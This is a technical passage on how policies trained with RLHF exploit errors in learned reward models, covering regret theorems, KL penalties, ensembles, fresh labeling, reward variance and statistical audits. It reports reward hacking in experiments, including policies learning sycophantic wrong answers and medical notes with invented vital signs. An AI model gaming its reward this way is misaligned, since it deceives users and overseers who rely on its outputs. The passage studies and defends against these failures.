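In principle, a good enough reward model is safe to optimize without limit. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) prove in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* that if the expected error on the test distribution is low enough, every policy that is optimal for the learned reward has low regret. But they also prove that, whatever error level a developer chooses, there are realistic test distributions for which a reward model can meet it and still lead to a policy with high regret.

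The theorems assume finite sets of states and actions, and a policy that fully optimizes the learned reward. Error here means the average size of the mistakes in the scores, a more demanding measure than accuracy.

A single prompt with finitely many possible responses is enough to show the reasoning. Let $\varepsilon$ be the average absolute error over the test distribution, as a fraction of the range of the true reward, and let $m$ be the test probability of the least likely response. Suppose the reward model's favorite response is not the best one. Its errors on the two responses must then add up to at least the true difference between them. Each response has probability $m$ or more, so these errors contribute at least $m$ times the difference to the average. Therefore

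$$\text{regret} \le \frac{\varepsilon}{m}$$

This guarantee is valid but useless for language models. A 100-token response whose tokens each had a 50% chance has a probability of about $10^{-30}$. Guaranteeing a regret below 10% would require an average error below $10^{-31}$, which no test set could confirm.

The negative result is even easier to prove. If some terrible response has a probability well below $\varepsilon$, the reward model can give it the highest score and still have an average error below $\varepsilon$. The policy that maximizes the reward model's score will then produce that response every time.

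Fluri and colleagues show that similar problems remain when training includes a penalty for moving away from the starting policy. Suppose a bad response has probability $p$ under the starting policy and all other responses have the same score. The formula for the optimal policy given earlier implies that the bad response will make up half of the policy's output if its score is higher than the others by only about $\beta\log(1/p)$. With a $\beta$ of 0.05, that is 0.35 for a one-in-1,000 response and 0.69 for a one-in-a-million response. If the response should have scored 1 point below the others, the average error is 0.00135 in the first case and 0.0000017 in the second. When the bad response is rarer, the scoring error has to be slightly larger for the policy to exploit it, but the error is also far harder to detect.

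A KL penalty can cap the damage when the scores have a limited range. If the highest and lowest possible scores differ by $B$, no response can become more than $e^{B/\beta}$ times as likely as it was before optimization. With $B = 1$ and $\beta = 0.05$, that cap is about 485 million, which is too high to rule out anything of interest. With $\beta = 0.5$, the cap is 7.4, so a one-in-1,000 response could make up at most 0.74% of the output. But the same limit would apply to excellent responses that were equally rare, so a penalty strong enough to be safe also prevents much of the improvement that training is meant to produce.

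*Can RLHF be More Efficient with Imperfect Reward Models?* (2025) describes the benefit of a penalty in terms of coverage, meaning how much more likely one policy is to produce a response than another. Without a penalty, an optimal policy always gives the top response. Two policies can then have almost the same reward but no responses in common, so the coverage factor between them is infinite. A penalty limits the policies under consideration to those whose response probabilities stay within a bounded ratio of the starting policy's.

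Coverage also connects the test error to the final policy. Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove that

$$\text{regret} \le \frac{C}{2\beta}\,\text{Var}(\text{error})$$

for a policy that exactly optimizes the learned reward minus the KL penalty, with regret measured on the true reward minus the same penalty. The variance of the reward model's error is over the distribution of labeled responses. $C$ is the largest factor by which any response is more likely after optimization than in that distribution, counting policies optimized for the learned reward, the true reward and every mixture of the two.

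If the reward model is off by 1 point on the one-in-1,000 response and right about everything else, the variance is only about 0.001. But if the policy ends up writing almost nothing but that response, $C$ is close to 1,000 and the product is about 1. A developer can reduce $C$ by moving the policy less or by labeling different responses, but measuring the error more precisely on the original responses would not reduce it.

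With best-of-n, a developer can move the policy less simply by not always taking the top response. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) proposes a version with separate parameters for the number of samples and for how far the output may stray from the starting policy. More samples then steadily improve the result instead of eventually making it worse. For comparison, choosing at random from the top 1% of responses would return a response with the one-in-1,000 flaw about 10% of the time, no matter how many responses the developer sampled.

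### Equal accuracy, different policies

These theorems are about worst cases, and don't show that training produces reward models with such errors. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, looked for these errors by training reward models that differed only in their random seeds. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, then trained five reward models from each one, which gave 25 reward models per size and task.

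The 25 models had almost the same accuracy on held-out pairs. At the largest size, 3 billion parameters, accuracy averaged 71.4% on Reddit summaries (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% on Anthropic's helpfulness data (standard deviation 0.6 points).

The reward models agreed much less once one of them selected the responses. In best-of-n, the selecting model rated its top choices much higher than the other models did, especially those with a different pretraining seed. Two models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses as the best of the same 16 more than half the time, on both tasks and at all sizes. During reinforcement learning, the models' rankings of the policy's responses increasingly diverged, most of all when the KL penalty was weak.

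The preference pairs evidently didn't determine how to score unusual responses, and the models scored them differently. Because accuracy barely differed between the models, it couldn't have shown which of them scored those responses well. Different seeds are also a much smaller change than the mismatched base models that hurt PPO in the experiments by Malik and colleagues.

If the errors differ from model to model, combining several models should cancel some of them. Such a group is called an ensemble. Suppose five reward models score response A at 3.0, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and all score response B at 0.7. The mean favors A, by 0.8 to 0.7, because of a single enthusiastic model. The minimum favors B, by 0.7 to 0.1. A less extreme rule subtracts a penalty for disagreement from the mean:

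$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i(x,y) - \lambda\,\text{Var}_i\big(r_i(x,y)\big)$$

With $\lambda = 0.5$, response A scores about 0.2 and B still scores 0.7. Such comparisons only make sense if the models' scores have a common zero point, which the Bradley–Terry loss doesn't provide. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small term to the loss that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair toward zero.

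Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) report the most optimistic results in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*. They followed Gao and colleagues' setup with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, and also tested proxies trained with 25% of the labels flipped. They saw no overoptimization in best-of-n when using the minimum or the disagreement penalty, even with 12,500 samples. With the noisy labels, the final gold reward was up to about 75% higher than with a single reward model. In PPO, the ensembles reduced overoptimization but needed a KL penalty of 0.01 to prevent it. A single reward model needed a penalty of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the final gold reward.

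Eisenstein and colleagues were less encouraged. On Reddit summaries, the best-of-n choices of a single large reward model beat the starting policy 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble whose members differed only in later training reached 87.3%, and one whose members also had different pretraining reached 90%. The ensembles with different pretraining also held up better in reinforcement learning. Pretraining several models is expensive, however, and the members still shared some errors:

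- On the helpfulness task, the share of responses written as lists rose to about half. In the preference data it was about 8%, for chosen and rejected responses alike.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and so did the longest passage they shared with the original post. The chosen summaries in the data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones.
- In a task that rewarded factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

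The growth in lists is the hardest change to anticipate, because the data had no imbalance that a developer could have found. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the scores of an ensemble's members differ on close calls but tend to be too similar on responses far from their training data, where all members can extrapolate in the same wrong direction.

The two groups probably disagree partly because they used different kinds of labels. Averaging removes the kind of error that random label noise and different seeds produce, but human preference data can also lead every model to the same mistake. A gold reward model may hide such mistakes too, since it can share the proxies' weaknesses. Eisenstein and colleagues found some evidence of this. They measured less overoptimization when they judged their policies with a large reward model trained on the same preference data than when they used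 a general language model that had never seen the data. People may therefore notice a decline sooner than the curves from simulated gold rewards suggest.

### Fresh labels from the current policy

Instead of making one reward model last, a developer can collect new comparisons of the current policy's responses and retrain the reward model on them. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If training covers a total distance $d$ in $k$ equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gold reward is

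$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\Big(a - b\log\frac{d}{k}\Big) = d\,(a - b\log d) + b\,d\log k$$

The last term is the gain from refreshing. Going from one round to two adds as much as going from two to four, so each further round adds less. The calculation assumes that $a$ and $b$ stay the same in every round and that the distances from each round can be summed. Gao and colleagues tested neither assumption.

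*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested iterated RLHF over four rounds, with a 7-billion-parameter gold model labeling responses to 1,000 prompts in each round. In the first round, the gold reward collapsed beyond a KL divergence of about 200 and fell below zero. By the fourth round, it stayed positive at that distance with every tested method of combining the data. Most methods improved little after the third round, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

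Training the reward model on the data from all rounds worked best, though this could be because it had more labels. But training on only the newest 1,000 prompts also clearly beat the first round, which used the same amount of data, so that improvement must have come from labeling more relevant responses. Averaging the reward models from successive rounds was no better than using the latest one.

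Restarting each round of training from the original policy was the most reliable option. When Wolf and colleagues instead continued from the previous round's policy, it could not recover from earlier overoptimization, even with a better reward model. The experiments used a policy with 410 million parameters and reward models with 70 or 160 million, so the number of useful rounds may differ for larger systems.

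Because repeating the whole cycle is expensive, Dandapanthula and colleagues ask which responses are worth labeling if a developer can correct the reward model only once. Labeling the starting policy's responses is a poor choice when the serious errors are rare. They instead sample from an "envelope distribution", which takes a policy optimized against the uncorrected reward model and gives extra weight to its less likely responses. This keeps $C$ low for every reward function close enough to the current one.

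One test of this idea used trivia questions for which the user had suggested a wrong answer. The starting policy, Qwen3.8-27B, gave the wrong answer only 3.1% of the time, but the judge rewarded agreement with the user, and optimizing against it raised the error rate to 37.7%. With 256 labels on the starting policy's answers, the error rate was still above 33%, because nearly all of those labels were for correct answers. With 256 labels from the envelope distribution instead, it fell to 2.1%. Collecting a label for every possible answer took about 450 draws from the envelope, compared with more than 14,000 from the starting policy.

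This may also explain why Wen and colleagues found no consistent benefit from testing reward models on responses from the policy they were about to optimize. Those responses were sampled before optimization, and the problems arise in the responses the policy produces afterward.

A second experiment was closer to actual use. A 4-billion-parameter model wrote medical notes from conversations between doctors and patients, and a judge scored them for completeness. The judge tended to overrate notes with invented vital signs, such as a blood pressure that nobody had mentioned. Dandapanthula and colleagues had a language model rewrite the judge's scoring criteria using eight labeled notes, then trained the policy against the new judge:

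| | Notes with three or more invented vital signs | Quality according to the reference model |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1.6% | 0.651 |
| Judge corrected with the starting policy's notes | 19.8% | 0.563 |
| Judge corrected with envelope notes | 1.0% | 0.658 |

Both corrected judges led to notes that the original judge rated as more complete. The envelope notes prevented the harm, but the gain in quality over the untrained model was tiny. The reference was another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, rather than a physician, and each result is an average of only three training runs.

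Dandapanthula and colleagues also compared the envelope with labeling the optimized policy's responses directly. They found that the extra weight on less likely responses was necessary when the judge overrated several kinds of bad response to different degrees. This is probably because the optimized policy concentrates on the most overrated kind, so fixing only that error would leave the next one to be exploited in the following round of training.

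Some recent work tries to keep the reward model up to date with the policy without new human labels. In *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*, Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) give the reward model access to the policy's internal activations and update a small part of it at every training step. Each update treats the response that the reward model itself scores highest for a prompt as chosen and the one it scores lowest as rejected. With a Llama 3 8B policy, this raised the win rate on AlpacaEval 2, an automated chat benchmark, from 30.2% to 38.2%. The reward model's accuracy on held-out UltraFeedback pairs rose from 72.3% to 78.6%.

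The activations seem essential. When Huang and colleagues updated only the reward model's final scoring layer, without the activations, the win rate on a summarization task fell from 75.3% to 66.9%. The full method raised it to 81.6%. These gains are substantial but don't show that the method corrects rare exploits. If the reward model wrongly gives a bad response the highest score, that response becomes the chosen response in the next update, and only a label from outside the loop would contradict it.

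## Correct rankings with rewards of the wrong size

In all the failures so far, the reward model ranks some responses wrongly. But a reward model can rank every response correctly and still be poor for training, because PPO and similar algorithms use the scores themselves, while accuracy depends only on their order.

Take a policy that is equally likely to write a good, a fair or a bad response to a prompt. Reinforcement learning makes responses that score above the policy's average reward more likely, and the others less likely. In the simplest case, the policy has one adjustable number per response, and a small training step changes that number in proportion to

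$$\text{push}(y) = \pi(y)\,\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)$$

where $\bar r$ is the policy's average reward. The table compares three reward models with the same perfect ranking. The last column uses the formula for the optimal policy given earlier, with $\beta = 0.05$:

| Reward model | Scores (good, fair, bad) | Push (good, fair, bad) | Optimal policy with KL penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| G | 1, 0, −1 | +0.333, 0, −0.333 | almost 100% good |
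| H | 0.01, 0, −0.01 | +0.003, 0, −0.003 | 40% good, 33% fair, 27% bad |
| J | 1, 0.98, −1 | +0.224, +0.218, −0.442 | 60% good, 40% fair |

All three are 100% accurate, and best-of-n would pick the same response with any of them. But H pushes the policy only a hundredth as hard as G, and under the KL penalty it would barely improve the policy even with unlimited training. Training with J quickly eliminates bad responses but does little to favor good ones over fair ones.

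The size of the score differences also matters when some rankings are wrong. Suppose that in each of ten pairs, only the better response cites a source. The reward model scores that response 0.1 higher than the other in nine pairs and 3 lower in the tenth. Its accuracy is 90%, but citing a source lowers the reward by 0.21 on average, so a policy that must either cite on all ten prompts or on none will learn not to cite.

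### Reward variance

Razin and colleagues measure how far apart a reward model's scores are with reward variance. For a given prompt, it's the variance of the scores over responses sampled from the policy:

$$\text{Var}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y' \sim \pi}\Big[\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big)^2\Big]$$

The right-hand side is half the average squared difference between the scores of two sampled responses. In the example, reward variance is 0.67 for G, 0.00007 for H and 0.88 for J. J has the highest variance although it barely distinguishes good responses from fair ones, so high variance doesn't mean that the scores are spread out where it matters. Multiplying all scores by $c$ multiplies the variance by $c^2$, so reward models can be compared this way only if their scores are on a common scale.

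Their main theorem says that low reward variance makes training slow, whatever the accuracy. Let $t$ be the training time needed to raise the average reward on some prompt by a chosen amount. Then

$$t \ge \frac{c}{V^{1/3}}$$

where $V$ is the reward variance under the starting policy, averaged over the training prompts. The constant $c$ depends on the size of the gain, the KL penalty, the maximum response length and how strongly the policy's outputs react to changes in its parameters. A thousandfold drop in variance raises the bound tenfold. The bound applies to the gold reward as well as the proxy.

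The one-number-per-response case, which researchers call a tabular policy, shows where the variance comes in. The pushes are the components of the gradient, so its squared length is

$$\sum_y \pi(y)^2\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)^2 \;\le\; \sum_y \pi(y)\big(r(y) - \bar r\big)^2 = \text{Var}$$

If the variance is tiny, so is the gradient. Razin and colleagues also prove that the higher derivatives are small, because a gradient that starts small could otherwise grow quickly. For tabular policies their bound is stronger. It grows as the inverse square root of the variance, so a thousandfold drop in variance raises it about 32-fold.

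These are lower bounds on time, so they guarantee that optimization is slow when reward variance is low, but they don't guarantee that higher variance will speed it up. *MMR1* (2025) proves a bound in the other direction, showing that for a basic policy gradient algorithm, the expected improvement is at least proportional to a prompt's reward variance. However, that improvement is in the reward being optimized, which may not be the gold reward.

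### Slow training with a perfect ranking

Razin and colleagues use the bound to construct an extreme case with two reward models. The first ranks every response correctly, but its scores all lie in a tiny interval, so training can take arbitrarily long. The second gives a score of 1 to a single very good response and scores near 0 to all the others, in exactly the wrong order. The only pairs it ranks correctly are those that include that top response, so with 1,000 possible responses its accuracy is 0.2%. Training with the second model still raises the gold reward quickly, as long as the starting policy generates the top response reasonably often and the KL penalty is small.

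The slow reward model in this construction is a version of H, and rescaling its scores would fix it. But the argument doesn't depend on scale. A reward model can give nearly the same score to everything the policy is likely to generate and a very different score to a response it almost never generates. Its scores then cover a wide range, but they rarely differ much among responses sampled from the policy.

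For the same reason, the best reward model depends on the policy, so a leaderboard with one ranking for all users can't show which is best for each user's policy. Suppose a reward model gives +1 to one excellent response and −1 to all others. If a policy generates that response 10% of the time, the reward variance is 0.36. If another policy generates it once in a million times, the variance is 0.000004. A second reward model that favors a different excellent response could have low variance for the first policy and high variance for the second. Razin and colleagues prove that training with either reward model can be arbitrarily slower than with the other, depending on the initial policy, even if the two policies have the same average gold reward.

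Accuracy is still desirable, but at almost any level of accuracy, some reward models train a policy quickly and others slowly. For best-of-n, a perfectly accurate reward model is provably always optimal, since it always picks the best response in the sample.

The theory makes two large simplifications. It assumes infinitely small training steps with exact gradients, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few sampled responses. The comparisons between reward models also assume a tabular policy, in which learning about one response has no effect on similar ones. The main lower bound doesn't need the tabular assumption.

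### Experiments

To test the theory with ordinary language models, Razin and colleagues used another reward model, ArmoRM, as the gold reward. They trained five proxies on UltraFeedback prompts with ArmoRM's labels. The proxies differed in their mix of training pairs from the starting policy, a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, and pairs from UltraFeedback's own responses. A sixth proxy was ArmoRM with its scores multiplied by 0.001 on half the prompts. This scaling preserves every ranking but nearly removes the training signal on those prompts. They optimized the policy with RLOO, a simpler relative of PPO that compares each response's reward with the rewards of other responses to the same prompt.

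| Reward model | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Accuracy on UltraFeedback responses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% policy pairs | 0.630 | 66.0% | 63.0% |
| 75% | 0.616 | 65.6% | 73.2% |
| 50% | 0.555 | 64.0% | 75.8% |
| 25% | 0.438 | 61.6% | 75.4% |
| 0% | 0.314 | 58.7% | 76.2% |
| Perfect ranking, low variance | 0.111 | 100% | 100% |
| Gold reward | 0.256 | 100% | 100% |

The perfectly accurate proxy raised the gold reward much more slowly than less accurate ones. During roughly the first pass over the prompts, training on a proxy even raised the gold reward faster than training on the gold reward itself, which had a lower variance than any of the five trained proxies. But with longer training, the gold reward leveled off sooner under the proxies and could start to fall.

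Halfway through the first pass, the gain in gold reward had a Pearson correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's responses. With six reward models, the approximate 95% interval for the 0.83 runs from 0.07 to 0.98. The effects of variance and accuracy are also hard to separate in this experiment, because among the five trained proxies, higher variance always came with higher accuracy on the policy's responses. Only the sixth, artificial proxy breaks this pattern, and normal training is unlikely to produce a reward model that gives nearly equal rewards to different responses on half its prompts.

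Razin and colleagues repeated the experiment in several other ways, all with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia policy. These are the correlations with the gain in gold reward. The last column averages variance with accuracy on both kinds of responses:

| Experiment | Reward variance | Accuracy on the policy's responses | Variance and accuracy combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 2.8B | 0.83 | −0.28 | 0.94 |
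| Pythia 1B | 0.41 | 0.29 | 0.89 |
| Pythia 1B, different gold reward | 0.39 | 0.26 | 0.73 |
| Pythia 1B, different normalization | 0.28 | 0.42 | 0.81 |
| Pythia 1B, first fine-tuned on the reward models' data | 0.26 | 0.05 | 0.29 |

Variance alone predicts the gold reward well only in the 2.8B experiment. It predicts the gain in the proxy reward much better, with correlations from 0.66 to 0.98. In the last row, the five trained proxies had almost the same variance, from 0.69 to 0.76, so variance could do little to distinguish them. The combination has the highest correlation in all five experiments, though only barely in the last.

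A short calculation shows why both are needed. For a tabular policy with equally likely responses, multiplying each push by how far that response's gold reward is from the average, and adding up, gives the initial rate at which the gold reward rises:

$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[r_{\text{gold}}] \;\propto\; \rho\;\sigma_{\text{proxy}}\;\sigma_{\text{gold}}$$

Here $\rho$ is the correlation between proxy and gold scores, which rises with accuracy, and the two $\sigma$ are their standard deviations. A proxy with a correlation of 0.6 and twice the spread of the gold reward would start 20% faster than the gold reward. But this can't fully explain the result with Pythia. By the earlier formula, an accuracy of 66% corresponds to a correlation of about 0.48, so the proxy with the highest variance should have been about a quarter slower than the gold reward.

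### Public reward models

Razin and colleagues also tested four public reward models on six starting policies. The table shows the gain in gold reward, averaged over three runs, with each reward model's score on the original RewardBench in the header:

| Starting policy | GRM Llama 3B (90.9) | GRM Gemma 2B (88.4) | Tulu 8B (74.5) | RM Gemma 2B (65.4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 0.148 | 0.176 | 0.173 | 0.108 |
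| Pythia 2.8B | 0.167 | 0.140 | 0.131 | 0.094 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.278 | 0.280 | 0.320 | 0.274 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.272 | 0.248 | 0.248 | 0.243 |
| Llama 3.2 1B Instruct | 0.124 | 0.105 | 0.097 | 0.101 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 0.099 | 0.096 | 0.091 | 0.094 |

The best reward model varies with the policy, as the theory predicts. But the model with the highest RewardBench score came first for four of the six policies, although its lead on one of those four is within the noise. Choosing by the benchmark would have worked reasonably well here.

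High reward variance does not make up for inaccurate ranking, as RM Gemma's results show. RM Gemma had the highest reward variance for all six policies, and training with it always produced the largest gain in the reward model's own score. But it was the least accurate on the policies' responses, at 64% to 68%, and never produced the largest gain in gold reward. For Pythia 1B, the largest gain in gold reward came from GRM Gemma, which had the lowest variance of the four reward models.

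How to raise reward variance usefully is an open question. Multiplying all scores by a constant also multiplies the noise in the gradient estimates, and doing so didn't change the trends in preliminary experiments. Razin and colleagues suggest training reward models to separate chosen and rejected responses by larger margins, but large margins don't guarantee a good ranking. In *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026), reward models trained on two safety-related datasets had fairly large margins but were less accurate on UltraFeedback than one trained on a dataset whose comparisons covered the test pairs better.

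### Normalizing rewards within a prompt

Some training algorithms remove the scale of the rewards. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples a group of responses to each prompt, subtracts the group's average score from each score, and divides by the group's standard deviation. Scores of 2.00, 2.01, 2.02 and 2.03 then give the same training signal as scores of −3, −1, 1 and 3, so reward model H would train a policy as fast as G. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) points out that with only two responses per prompt, the training signal depends only on which one scored higher. In the example with citations, the nine small correct leads would then outweigh the one large error.

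But normalization also magnifies meaningless differences. If four responses are equally good and their scores differ by 0.01 because of noise, GRPO gives them advantages as large as it would for real differences in quality. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, for a given amount of reward noise, the minimum error in the gradient estimate is inversely proportional to reward variance. *Pref-GRPO* (2025) describes the consequences in image generation, where reward models often give similar images almost identical scores and the policy exploits spurious differences.

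*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) tested GRPO with and without dividing by the standard deviation of the rewards. With a Bradley–Terry reward model, leaving out the division improved win rates on two chat benchmarks and made the responses more diverse. With sparse, noise-free rewards, it made little difference. Normalization therefore solves slow training only if the small differences between scores are reliable, which accuracy on pairs with large quality gaps can't establish.

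*ReDit* (2025) goes further and adds random noise to rewards that take only a few values, citing Razin and colleagues' theorems as justification. It reports faster training and better results. The theorems don't really explain these gains. Independent noise raises the proxy's standard deviation but lowers its correlation with the gold reward by the same factor, so the two effects cancel in the formula above.

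### Ranking errors that help

*When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, a 2026 follow-up from the same Princeton group, examines which scoring errors slow the policy's improvement. It finds that the policy can get stuck on mediocre responses. Suppose the best response has a gold reward of 1 and a probability of 1%, a mediocre one has a reward of 0.8 and a probability of 20%, and everything else has a reward of −1. The average reward is −0.62. Multiplying each response's probability by its advantage over that average gives a push of 0.2 × 1.42 = 0.284 for the mediocre response and 0.01 × 1.62 = 0.016 for the best one, so the mediocre response gains about 18 times as fast. Once it dominates, the average reward is close to 0.8, and the best response has little advantage left and is rarely sampled.

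If a proxy wrongly gives the mediocre response −1 as well, the policy moves straight toward the best one. The paper proves that the time saved can be arbitrarily large if the best response is rare enough at the start. A proxy that scored the mediocre response −0.99 could provide practically the same benefit with no ranking error, so the benefit depends on the size of the reward.

Other ranking errors hardly matter. If two responses both score below the policy's average reward, training makes both less likely, whichever ranks higher. The paper therefore proposes a harm-aware accuracy, which does not count a ranking error if every rejected response scores below the policy's average.

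In a test with 13 reward models and four starting policies, harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in gold reward better than ordinary accuracy did. But the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving less weight to responses that the policy is unlikely to write didn't consistently help. The paper suggests that there may be a limit to how well any measure based only on rankings can predict the gain, because rankings contain so little information about the gold reward.

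The same problem can appear when a program checks the answers. In the paper, a small Qwen model was trained to follow two instructions at once. When each instruction earned half the reward, the model sometimes learned only the easier one, but it could learn both when it was rewarded only for following both. The difference mattered mainly when one instruction was much easier at the start, with some exceptions where partial credit worked better. If the model almost never follows both instructions, it needs partial credit to have anything to learn from.

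### Equally good answers

Higher reward variance is not always better, because some prompts have many equally good answers. If a user asks for a color of the rainbow and the policy always names a correct one, the ideal reward variance is zero. A reward model that scores "red" higher than "green" would train the policy to answer "red" every time.

The Ties domain of RewardBench 2 (Malik and colleagues) tests for this with two criteria. Every correct answer should score higher than every incorrect one, and the gap between correct and incorrect answers should be larger than the gap between the highest and lowest correct ones. Suppose a prompt asks for a color of the rainbow, the correct colors score between 1 and 4, and the best wrong answer scores 0.9. The reward model passes the first criterion but fails the second, because the lowest correct color beats the best wrong answer by only 0.1,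 while the correct colors differ by up to 3. The reward therefore depends far more on which correct color the policy names than on whether the color is correct.

A reward model can beat another on ordinary accuracy and still score much lower on Ties. Skywork's 4-billion-parameter V2 model, built on Qwen3, averages 77.1% on the other five domains, compared with 73.6% for a 70-billion-parameter reward model that Malik and colleagues trained. On Ties, Skywork's model scores 67.4 and theirs scores 88.3. The Ties score combines both criteria, so it doesn't show how much of this gap comes from margins alone.

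### Calibration error

In experiments by Wen and colleagues, expected calibration error was a much worse predictor of policy regret than accuracy was, even though it takes the size of score differences into account. It turns these differences into probabilities with the Bradley–Terry formula, groups pairs by predicted probability, and averages the gap between predicted and actual frequencies.

A reward model can be perfectly calibrated and still be useless. If it gives every response almost the same score and ranks pairs at random, it predicts a 50% chance for each pair and is right half the time, so its calibration error is about zero. Another reward model might rank every pair correctly but score the preferred response only 0.1 higher. It predicts a 52% chance and is right every time, so its calibration error is 48 points, even though it's ideal for best-of-n. Multiplying its scores by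 50 would nearly eliminate that error without changing any best-of-n choice. Calibration compares the scores with how often people prefer a response, but the speed of training depends on how the scores are spread over a particular policy's responses.

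## How to break accuracy down and test what it misses

A developer can check for most of the failures described so far before training a policy. A sensible audit has six steps:

1. Choose the slices before scoring any reward model.
2. Report each slice's accuracy with its number of pairs and a confidence interval.
3. Compare reward models on the same pairs.
4. Allow for the number of slices before calling any of them weak.
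5. Search for weaknesses that the chosen slices don't cover.
6. Run a small best-of-n test and have an independent judge evaluate the selected responses.

Slices are much smaller than the whole test set, so chance affects their results more, and much of the work is telling real weaknesses from noise.

### Choosing the slices

The developer should choose the slices before looking at the results, because anyone who searches a test set long enough will find some subset on which the reward model did badly by chance. Useful properties to slice by include a pair's source, the behavior it tests, its language, its difficulty, its annotator's group, and which language model wrote each response.

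Accuracy can also be broken down by which model wrote each response, though this is easy to overlook. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) examined five strong reward models and found biases toward the styles of particular language models, as well as the familiar problems with length, sycophancy and overconfidence. A reward model that favors one model's style will look accurate when that model wrote the better response and inaccurate when it wrote the worse one. Recording the source of both the chosen and rejected responses separates these cases.

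Shortcuts also differ between slices. *UNMASK* (2026) presents a method for finding text features that predict a label and applies it to each domain of RewardBench 2. In the safety domain, the strongest cue was apologetic refusal language, with an odds ratio of 161. In the focus domain, length and formatting marked the rejected responses, and in factuality the main cue was Markdown headers. A developer who knows the cue for a domain can report accuracy separately for the pairs in which that cue predicts the wrong response.

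Splitting a test set by several properties at once quickly produces tiny slices. The human votes that Frick and colleagues collected cover 20 chatbots, which can form 190 different pairs, so each pair has an average of only 84 votes. A test set can usually support at most a dozen or two slices.

### How precise a slice's accuracy is

If a reward model ranks a share $a$ of $n$ independent pairs correctly, the approximate 95% confidence interval is

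$$a \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)}{n}}$$

At 70% accuracy, the margin is about 9 points for 100 pairs and 3 points for 1,000. Halving it takes four times as many pairs. These are the margins on Frick and colleagues' votes for a reward model that agrees with 60% of them:

| Slice | Votes | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| English | 8,842 | ±1.0 points |
| Chinese | 1,823 | ±2.2 |
| German | 568 | ±4.0 |
| Korean | 338 | ±5.2 |
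| Average pairing of two chatbots | 84 | ±10.5 |

The true margins are somewhat wider because some votes are ties and don't count toward accuracy. Even in this large dataset, a 5-point weakness in Korean could easily go unnoticed.

The formula fails when accuracy is close to 0% or 100%. If a reward model gets all 30 pairs in a slice right, the formula gives a margin of zero, although a model with a true accuracy of 90% would also get all 30 right about 4% of the time. The Wilson interval, a common alternative, runs from 89% to 100% here.

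The formula also assumes that the pairs are independent. Frick and colleagues' test with checkable answers has five pairs for each prompt, and a reward model that misunderstands the prompt may get all five wrong. With $m$ pairs per prompt and a correlation of $\rho$ between their results, the effective number of pairs is

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

With five pairs per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 between pairs from the same prompt, 500 pairs provide only as much information as about 227 independent ones. Computing the confidence interval by resampling whole prompts instead of individual pairs accounts for this correlation.

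### Comparing two reward models

When two reward models score the same pairs, an unusually hard set lowers both accuracies, so the difference between them is more reliable than a comparison of two separate intervals suggests. Only the pairs on which the models disagree affect the difference. If model A alone is right on $b$ of the $N$ pairs and model B alone is right on $c$, the difference in accuracy is

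$$\frac{b-c}{N} \pm \frac{1.96}{N}\sqrt{b + c - \frac{(b-c)^2}{N}}$$

Suppose reward model A scores 72% and model B scores 69%, each on 1,000 pairs. If they were tested on separate sets, the margin of error on the 3-point difference would be 4 points. If they were tested on the same pairs and disagree on only 100, with A right on 65 and B on 35, the margin shrinks to 2 points, and A is very likely better. If they disagree on 300 pairs, split 165 to 135, the margin is 3.4 points and the difference could be chance. Readers can't distinguish these cases from the two accuracies alone, which is a good reason to publish the result for each pair.

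### False alarms and the weakest slice

Suppose a developer tests 20 independent slices for weakness at the 5% level, and the reward model has no real weakness in any of them. The chance of at least one false alarm is

$$1 - 0.95^{20} \approx 64\%$$

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each slice has to reach 0.25%. This keeps the chance of any false alarm at 5% or below, but it misses many real weaknesses. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the expected share of false alarms among the flagged slices. The developer sorts the $m$ p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

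$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m} \times 0.05$$

and flags the $k$ slices with the smallest p-values. Suppose the five smallest of ten p-values are 0.001, 0.008, 0.012, 0.030 and 0.041, and the others are above 0.05. Without correction, five slices look weak. Bonferroni's threshold is 0.005, which leaves one. The Benjamini–Hochberg thresholds are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015, 0.020 and 0.025, so the procedure flags three.

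The lowest of many noisy accuracy measurements also tends to be below that slice's true accuracy. If a reward model's true accuracy is 70% on each of 20 slices of 100 pairs, the lowest measured accuracy will average about 61%. With 1,000 pairs per slice, it will average about 67%. Worst-group accuracy and other summaries that depend on the lowest few slices share this bias. The cleanest remedy is to collect new pairs for the suspicious slice and test only that slice.

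### Partial pooling of small slices

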